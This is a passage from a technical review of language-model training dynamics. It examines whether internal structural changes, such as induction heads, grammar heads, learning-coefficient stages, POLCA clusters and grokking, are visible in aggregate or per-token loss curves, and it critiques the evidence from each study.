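|---|---|---|
| Training step | One main run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model | Up to 300 billion tokens |
| Amount of data | 50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
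| Model size | 60 models, each trained on 10 billion tokens | About 400 million to 6 billion parameters |

In each of the three cases, they fitted a sigmoid to every validation token's loss, collected the learning times and averaged the centred pulses. They combined these into a predicted rate of descent, which closely matched the measured rate. Only the first case describes events inside a single run. In the other two, a token's "learning time" is the amount of data or the model size at which its loss drops, so the fits compare separate models.

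Learning times had a long tail, with many tokens learned early and ever fewer later, as the convexity argument requires. The model tended to learn tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, and it learned code last. It also learned tokens later if they were rare or if it could predict them only from a long context.

The team also repeated the analysis on a much smaller model (19 million parameters), using four combinations of training text and tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The reconstruction explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the rate of descent.

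This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the learning times come from the same token losses that make up the aggregate. The team got stronger evidence from experiments that changed the distribution of learning times. In one, a small transformer learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions of lengths 1 to 10. When all lengths were equally common, the model mastered them in order of length, and the average loss fell almost in a straight line. Gradual training therefore does not automatically produce a power law.

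In another experiment, the team restarted this arithmetic model partway through training and gave it more of the examples it would normally have learned soon afterwards. The model reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times sooner, depending on the restart point. The learning times moved earlier, while the pulses stayed about the same height.

A similar change to the training text of a 290-million-parameter language model made its validation loss fall 11% faster. Changes in the data schedule can therefore mislead changepoint analysis. A new mixture can steepen the validation curve by bringing many learning times forward, which can produce a kink even if the model learns only mechanisms it would have learned anyway.

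### What the sigmoid fits leave open

This decomposition assigns each token only one main drop in loss. Michaud and colleagues saw most tokens improve at several model sizes, and if the same is true over training, a single learning time is a crude summary. The fits allow a token's loss to rise instead of fall, but a token whose loss falls, rises and falls again is still assigned a single learning time τ.

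A good fit also doesn't prove that a token's loss dropped abruptly. When λ is tiny and d is very large, the visible part of a sigmoid is nearly a straight line, so it can fit a steadily falling loss very well even though the fitted learning time is almost arbitrary. A sigmoid can also approximate an exponential decay if its learning time falls before training began. The fits show abrupt learning only if the drops are short compared with the training run. Wang and colleagues report a median λ of 0.313 without a unit of time, so readers can't convert it into steps. Their example curves show clear drops, but the team chose tokens with a strong signal for these examples.

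The shared pulse is also an average. The team compared seven kinds of text, including code and mathematics, and found average pulses of almost identical shape, though the typical λ was about 36% higher for code than for English factual text. These averages can agree even if each one mixes very abrupt tokens with very gradual ones. The average pulse is enough to reconstruct the aggregate curve, which depends only on averages, but it gives little information about individual tokens.

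A smooth power law may not need hidden jumps at all. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, derive one from the last stage of a language model, where a function called softmax turns a score for every token in the vocabulary into probabilities. To give one token nearly all the probability, the scores have to be far apart. Let β be their spread:

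1. For sharply peaked predictions, the remaining loss is proportional to 1/β, so the gradient that increases β is proportional to 1/β².
2. If β grows at a rate proportional to 1/β², then β³ grows in proportion to time.
3. The spread β therefore grows like t^(1/3), and the remaining loss shrinks like t^(−1/3).

A one-layer network trained to imitate another behaved this way, even though its data had no power-law structure. Liu and colleagues then fitted the test losses of Pythia models and found exponents close to 1/3 when they measured time as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. OLMo models gave similar results. In Pythia, the spread of the scores stopped growing while the loss kept falling, which the simple derivation doesn't explain. The team suspects the weights were still changing direction.

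The exponent doesn't show which account is right, because the artificial task of Michaud and colleagues has a predicted exponent of 0.4/1.4, or 0.29, which is also close to 1/3. The two mechanisms could also operate together. The arithmetic experiment suggests that softmax doesn't fix the shape of every loss curve, but it doesn't refute Liu and colleagues, who claim the 1/3 exponent only for a middle stage of learning. Their account doesn't require a sudden drop in loss on any token, so the loss curves of individual tokens are a better test than the aggregate curve.

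### Sudden changes that recur across runs

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained the same 124-million-parameter model five times, with different initial weights and a different data order each time. They measured the loss on one million tokens of unseen text at 222 checkpoints per run. The loss on many tokens dropped or rose suddenly, often at similar points in all five runs. Chance fluctuations or unusual batches would not recur this way, so the result addresses much of Michaud and colleagues' concern about noise.

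Chang and colleagues also measured how similar each token's curves were between runs. For a typical token, the curve from another run was closer to the original than the curves of 99.93% of other tokens were. This comparison covers the whole curve, including how high the loss is, so it doesn't measure jumps specifically. A more relevant measure is the time when a token's smoothed loss first got halfway from random guessing to its lowest value. On a logarithmic scale, that time had a correlation of 0.84 between runs. Token frequency alone explained 76% of the variation in timing, which accounts for much of this consistency.

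How sudden a change looks also depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, which grew from 100 steps at the start of training to 25,000 at the end of the million-step run. A late change that appears between two neighbouring checkpoints may have taken thousands of steps.

The team argues that the recurring changes reveal dependencies between skills. The text was randomly shuffled, so the data didn't differ systematically from one step to another. If the loss on a token drops suddenly at about the same step in every run, the model has probably just reached a state from which it can learn the relevant pattern. Such a drop makes a structural change plausible but doesn't identify one, because the team notes that a model can reach the same loss through different internal strategies.

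The individual curves were too irregular for sigmoids, so Chang and colleagues fitted flexible curves that could rise and fall several times, which also captured forgetting. Among 269 tokens that ended with a very low loss but had large increases during training, 92% had a sudden rise of more than 1.7 nats that later reversed. Such rises can hide even a change that affects many tokens at once, because rises in some tokens' loss cancel falls in others' in the aggregate, as in the zero-sum learning that Mircea and colleagues describe.

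An early drop in loss can also be misleading. The team looked at 122 tokens that seemed to be among the earliest learned, although they were very unlikely given the four tokens before them. For 89% of these, the loss reached its minimum within the first 1,000 steps, then rose and fluctuated for the rest of the run. The model had briefly given them a slightly higher probability, probably while it was still predicting tokens by their overall frequency, and it almost never improved on random guessing by more than 5%. A learning time fitted to such a token would mark a point where the model learned nothing lasting.

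Storing the token losses takes few resources compared with training. One million losses at each of 222 checkpoints, at four bytes each, take up less than a gigabyte. Single-token curves are noisy, so an analyst will usually want to average them in groups, as researchers do when they look for clusters of hidden breakthroughs. But if the analyst selects tokens because their losses fell at step 40,000, their average will fall there too, even if every drop was noise. Selecting the group in one run and testing it in another with a different seed avoids this problem.

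## Which internal changes have shown up in the loss

Averaging hides most abrupt learning, but a few changes are large and sudden enough to be visible in the aggregate loss curve. To identify these, researchers need evidence from a source other than the aggregate loss. The best evidence comes from experiments that alter when or whether a structure forms, such as Olsson and colleagues' experiments with modified attention heads. Most other studies look for a sudden change in some measurement of the network.

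### Grammar heads in BERT

Apart from induction heads, the best-documented case comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained a BERT model of about 110 million parameters with three random seeds. In every run, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000.

A single steep drop in a BERT model's training loss covered two changes. The first involved attention heads, some of which specialise in one grammatical relation. In "she bought a red car", one head might link "red" to "car" and another "car" to "bought". For each relation, the team picked the head that was best at finding the linked word, then measured how often these heads were right on newspaper text. This score jumped at the start of the drop and then levelled off. The second change came while the loss was still falling, when the model's results on a grammar test (the 67 categories that Manna and colleagues also used) began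 to improve sharply.

A scheduled change in the settings is an unlikely cause, since the warm-up had ended at step 10,000. Both changes also stayed abrupt when the team measured progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by steps.

To test whether the heads mattered, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training objective:

λ × (total attention between grammatically linked words).

A positive λ suppresses the heads and a negative λ promotes them. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, with the extra term left out of the loss.

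| Version | Loss, in nats | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Heads suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Heads promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Heads suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Neither the jump in the attention score nor the sudden improvement in grammar clearly occurred when the heads were suppressed throughout. This is good evidence that the grammar results depend on these heads or on something closely tied to them.

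The link to the loss is less certain. The suppressed model's loss curve still had a break at about step 6,000, which the team attributes to a competing strategy based on more distant words. The learning rate was still rising then, so the warm-up may have contributed. The penalty also isn't very specific, because grammatically linked words are often neighbours, and the suppressed model paid less attention to neighbouring words in general. Among 25 public BERT models that differ only in random seed, the attention score did not correlate significantly with the loss or the grammar score.

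The suppressed model also changed in ways that its loss curve didn't show. The team masked one token in text segments of different lengths and tracked how well the model predicted it. Predictions improved suddenly for the longest segments first and then for shorter and shorter ones, while the validation loss declined smoothly. In the normal model, predictions for all lengths improved together during the steep drop. We would expect this difference if such improvements bend the curve only when they coincide. However, the normal model changed later in training, when checkpoints were further apart, so improvements at slightly different times could look simultaneous.

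### Stages found from the loss surface

Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes without choosing a skill in advance. They tracked the *local learning coefficient*, λ, which is lower when the weights can move more without raising the loss much. The volume of nearby weights with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε decreases. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, these weights span a width of 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near the minimum and λ is 1/4.

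To estimate the coefficient at a checkpoint, the team moved the weights randomly around their checkpoint values and measured the average rise in loss. They then divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient briefly stopped changing. They did this for a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and a 50,000-parameter transformer trained on linear regression. In the regression task, each sequence contains example inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule, and the model has to predict the next output.

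| Model | Steps | Main change the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences and starts to use position |
| | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| | After 17,000 | None |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
| | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
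| | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights shrink to zero |
| | After 320,000 | None |

The team reports that the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are clearly visible in the regression model's loss, but the language model's boundaries are not clearly visible in its loss. Each run has four boundaries, so two of the eight were clearly visible.

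This does not contradict the induction-head bump, because a boundary marks a pause in the coefficient, not the moment of fastest learning. The loss could bend between steps 8,500 and 17,000 without any visible feature at either step.

The later regression stages suggest another reason why a change may not show up in the loss. The model got worse on inputs several times larger than normal, but the test loss averages over typical inputs, where the model was still improving. More data or better statistics would not reveal the deterioration in that average.

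The main stages recurred in five runs of each model with different seeds, so they are unlikely to be noise. Their exact boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the use of a logarithmic time axis. The team looked for matching internal changes after finding the stages, so some matches are likely to be coincidences. The match with induction heads is more convincing than most, because other researchers had already defined the test for them.

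The coefficient is expensive to track. For the 3-million-parameter model, estimating it at every checkpoint took about 200 hours on a data-centre GPU.

### Splitting the loss by token and direction

A single token's loss can also hide changes, because predicting the token may depend on several skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore split the loss twice, first by token and then by the direction in which the weights moved. They call the method POLCA and apply it in four steps:

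1. **Choose directions.** At regular intervals, find the direction in weight space along which the average loss curves most sharply, excluding directions already chosen.
2. **Divide the change in loss.** For each token and direction, multiply the slope of the token's loss along the direction by the distance the weights moved along it, then add a small correction for curvature.
3. **Add up the changes.** The running total is the token's *projected loss* along that direction.
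4. **Group the tokens.** For each direction, cluster the tokens whose projected losses follow similar curves.

Suppose the weights move 0.02 units along one direction, where a token's loss has a slope of −3 nats per unit, and 0.01 units along another, where the slope is +4. Ignoring curvature, the two movements change the token's loss by −0.06 and +0.04 nats. Because these changes partly cancel, the token's ordinary loss falls by only 0.02 nats, a smaller change than either movement would produce alone.

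The team first tried this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 output digits over 10,000 training steps, along 50 directions. They were interested in the skill of carrying a 1 from the previous column, which they could label directly from the sums.

In the cluster of ordinary loss curves that was richest in carries, 51% of the curves involved a carry. This is barely better than chance, since adding two random numbers produces a carry into the tens column 45% of the time and into the hundreds column 49.5% of the time. In the best POLCA cluster, 97% of the curves involved a carry, and the cluster contained about 74% of the relevant carries.

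The team applied the greatest-slope-change rule to every curve to look for late breakthroughs. They counted a cluster as having a *hidden breakthrough* if its curves broke, on average, after step 1,000, by which time the mean loss had levelled off.

| Curves used for clustering | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 1.9% |
| POLCA without the curvature correction | 30.7% |
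| POLCA | 35.5% |
| POLCA with random directions | 3.1% |

The second model had 40 million parameters and learned from English Wikipedia. Kangaslahti and colleagues tracked the loss on 12,600 tokens along 30 directions and dropped four directions along which the average loss rose. Of the 26 directions left, 22 had at least one cluster that fit a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Some clusters had sudden changes in projected loss while their ordinary loss stayed smooth. Clusters based on ordinary loss curves had breakthroughs only very early in training.

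The team doesn't report a share of hidden breakthroughs for the English model, or how often a random group of tokens would fit a simple description. The grammatical clusters are still informative because the method formed them without access to grammatical labels.

### Could noise produce the late breakthroughs?

The 35.5% figure depends on a rule that always returns a step and has no threshold for noise. On a flat, noisy curve, the largest change in slope is about equally likely to occur at any step, so over 10,000 steps its average position is near step 5,000. That is well past the cut-off of 1,000, so the rule would count a cluster of pure noise as a hidden breakthrough.

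A small amount of noise could make a cluster's average break much later. Suppose most tokens in a cluster break at step 500, while the rest have projected losses so noisy that the rule picks random steps, which average 5,000. The average break passes step 1,000 once the noisy tokens make up more than about 11% of the cluster, since 0.89 × 500 + 0.11 × 5,000 is about 1,000. A median would be much less sensitive to these tokens.

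Clustering offers less protection against random movement of the weights than it seems to. The same movement affects every token, so if the weights jitter along a direction, the losses of tokens whose slopes have the same sign move together, and those of tokens with the opposite slope move the other way. In the English model, two clusters of similar noun phrases mirrored each other in this way. The method would group such tokens neatly even if the movement was random.

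For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues removed the tokens whose projected loss rose overall. These made up 47% of tokens in the arithmetic model and 53% in the English model, close to the half that pure noise would produce. Real conflicts between tokens could also produce these percentages.

The random directions provide the best evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation, since the same rule found late breakthroughs in only 3.1% of their clusters. But they aren't an ideal control. A random direction reflects a little of everything the network learns, including the large early improvements, so its greatest bend will usually be early. POLCA's directions, by contrast, are the most sharply curved ones, where weights tend to oscillate most. A better control would keep POLCA's directions, shuffle the order of the movements after step 1,000, and repeat the clustering and search.

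The 0% result for ordinary loss also needs careful interpretation. The team set the cut-off where the mean loss levels off, and the rule finds only the largest bend in each curve. If a curve had an early drop of 2 nats, the rule would miss a later drop of 0.1 nats, even if the later drop was easy to see. The comparison between 0% and 35.5% therefore gives little information about how large the late changes were.

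The carrying result is the more reliable of the two because it doesn't depend on this rule. It shows that moving along some directions affects carries and non-carries differently. With random directions, the best cluster was still 90% carries, which suggests that splitting the loss matters more than the exact choice of directions. Neither result identifies a circuit, and the team didn't test whether blocking movement along one direction would stop the model from learning to carry.

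### Changes in generated text and hidden states

Measurements other than the loss can also mislead. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter character-level model on Shakespeare with five seeds. They regularly generated text and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Between about epochs 230 and 250, the average length of correct words grew from 1.5 towards 2.5 characters. The number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply.

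Hong and Hong also split the generated text into windows of 21 words and calculated the ratio of the variance to the mean for the number of correct words per window. This ratio fell from about 1 to below 1, while the same ratio for incorrect words rose from below 1 to about 1. The switch would occur in any model that learns to spell, however gradually, although they interpret it as a sign of sudden reorganisation. If each word is independently correct with probability p, the number of correct words has a mean of 21p and a variance of 21p(1 − p), so the ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect words. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second does the reverse.

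The changes in word length and vocabulary don't follow from this calculation, but the way the model generated text may have exaggerated them. The listed settings include greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable character. If one character's probability rises from slightly below another's to slightly above it, the output can switch abruptly from one to the other.

Hong and Hong say the training and validation losses were smooth, but they plot neither and report no changepoint test. Since they measured only the generated text, the study is weak evidence both that a structural change occurred and that it didn't appear in the loss.

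Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, measured hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes for its inputs. Yang attached a simple clustering model to them, without letting it influence the network's training. The main quantity is the ratio

β/β_c, with β_c = 1/(largest variance of the hidden states in any direction).

Here β is the precision of the clusters (one divided by their variance). When the ratio passes 1, the clusters are narrower than the overall spread of the hidden states, and a single central cluster can split into several.

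Yang also intervened in networks partway through training. The ratio changed within a single batch, while the training loss stayed within its usual noise. The time of an intervention is known, but an imposed change may not resemble a circuit that forms naturally. Even a lasting shift smaller than the noise between batches can be detected with enough readings, as in the earlier CUSUM examples.

### Grokking in the training and test loss

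Grokking, the delayed generalisation described in the first section, shows why it matters which loss an analyst examines. Yang trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 97, using 30% of the possible sums and three random seeds. On average, the network had memorised the training sums by step 253, but its accuracy on the other sums rose sharply only at about step 8,900.

By then the training loss could hardly fall any further. If a network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.999, its loss is 0.001 nats, so generalising can lower the loss by at most that much. On unseen sums, guessing among 97 answers gives a loss of 4.57 nats, so the test loss can fall by more than 4 nats. A structural change that is obvious in the test loss can therefore be almost invisible in the training loss.

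The training loss may still contain a faint signal. Yang used the whole training set for every update, which removes sampling noise, and a logarithmic scale might reveal tiny changes. Ruling this out would require a proper changepoint test.

Yang's ratio passed 1 at about step 37, before the network had memorised the sums. It passed 1 just as early in three control runs without weight decay, none of which generalised within 50,000 steps. Passing 1 may be necessary for generalising in this task, but it does not mean the network will generalise.

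The same delay occurs in other tasks. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) trained a 1.5-million-parameter model to turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and a 150,000-parameter model to track how deeply brackets are nested. Of 13 runs on the command task, 12 eventually generalised, after about 1,700 steps at the highest learning rate and 115,000 at the lowest. There was no sign beforehand in the training loss or accuracy that this would happen.

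Xu did find a warning of generalisation in how much the order of updates matters. The method updates the network on two batches in one order, repeats this in the other order, and compares the resulting weights. The difference rose sharply before the network generalised in all 11 command runs where Xu could date both events, and in all 15 bracket runs that generalised. Amplifying the difference brought generalisation about 32% sooner on commands and 50% sooner on brackets, so the link is probably not a coincidence.

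These networks trained repeatedly on small datasets. The gap between training and test loss matters less when a team pretrains on fresh text than when it reuses the same text many times.

### Why these cases don't give a rate

The table lists the main cases, including two from earlier sections. "No" means that the researchers saw or reported no clear sign of the change in the loss, which may still have contained one.

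| Change | Independent measure | Visible in the aggregate loss? | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form (Olsson and colleagues) | Attention test and modified architecture | Yes, as a bump | Small models with two to six layers |
| Grammar heads form (Chen and colleagues) | Attention test and suppression | Yes, as a steep drop | 110 million |
| Predictions improve at successive text lengths, with grammar heads suppressed (Chen and colleagues) | Masked-word test | No | 110 million |
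| Four stage boundaries in a language model (Hoogland and colleagues) | Local learning coefficient | No | 3 million |
| Four stage boundaries in a regression model (Hoogland and colleagues) | Local learning coefficient | Two of four | 50,000 |
| Carrying in addition (Kangaslahti and colleagues) | Carry labels in POLCA clusters | No | 9 million |
| Grammatical patterns in English (Kangaslahti and colleagues) | POLCA clusters | No | 40 million |
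| Longer words in generated text (Hong and Hong) | Word counts | Reportedly not | 3.6 million |
| Generalisation in modular addition (Yang) | Accuracy on unseen sums | Hardly in training, but expected in test loss | About 0.2 million |
| Generalisation on commands and brackets (Xu) | Accuracy on unseen examples | Not in training, but expected in test loss | 1.5 million and 150,000 |
| Image encoders lose readable factors (Kakati) | Linear readout | No | Small |

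The cases in these rows weren't drawn at random, so the fraction that show up in the loss, perhaps a quarter, may not hold for structural changes in general. Changes that are visible in the loss are more likely to be investigated thoroughly, because a steep drop leads researchers to look for a cause. The work on induction heads, for example, began when Chris Olah noticed a bump in a loss curve. On the other hand, researchers who propose a new way to detect changes have good reason to present changes that don't show up in the loss, and several of the "no" rows come from such papers. These two biases work in opposite directions but don't necessarily cancel.

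There is also no agreed way to count changes. In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, the parts of the induction circuit started to connect in the second stage, previous-token heads developed in the third and induction heads formed in the fourth. That could be one change or three. Their two models show two visible changes out of eight if each boundary counts as a change, but one out of two if each model counts once. POLCA makes counting harder because one event can produce clusters along several directions. The 35.5% is a share of clusters, and the number of distinct changes behind them is unknown.

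Most of the models are tiny by current standards, and it isn't clear whether this makes internal changes easier or harder to see in the loss. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained their English model on 8,192 tokens per step, compared with 33.6 million for the largest *K2-Horizon* model. With independent noise, the smaller model's training loss would fluctuate about 64 times as much, so changes hidden by noise in a small run could be visible in a bigger one. But a bigger model also learns many more skills, and each may affect a smaller share of the text.

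Estimating the share of internal changes that show up in the loss would require a list of changes drawn up before anyone looked at the loss, with a test for each change at closely spaced checkpoints and across several seeds. Someone who didn't know the test results would then search the loss curves with a fixed false-alarm rate. The first estimates would still be rough. If 3 of 10 listed changes were visible, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 65%, and it would apply only to that kind of model and that list.
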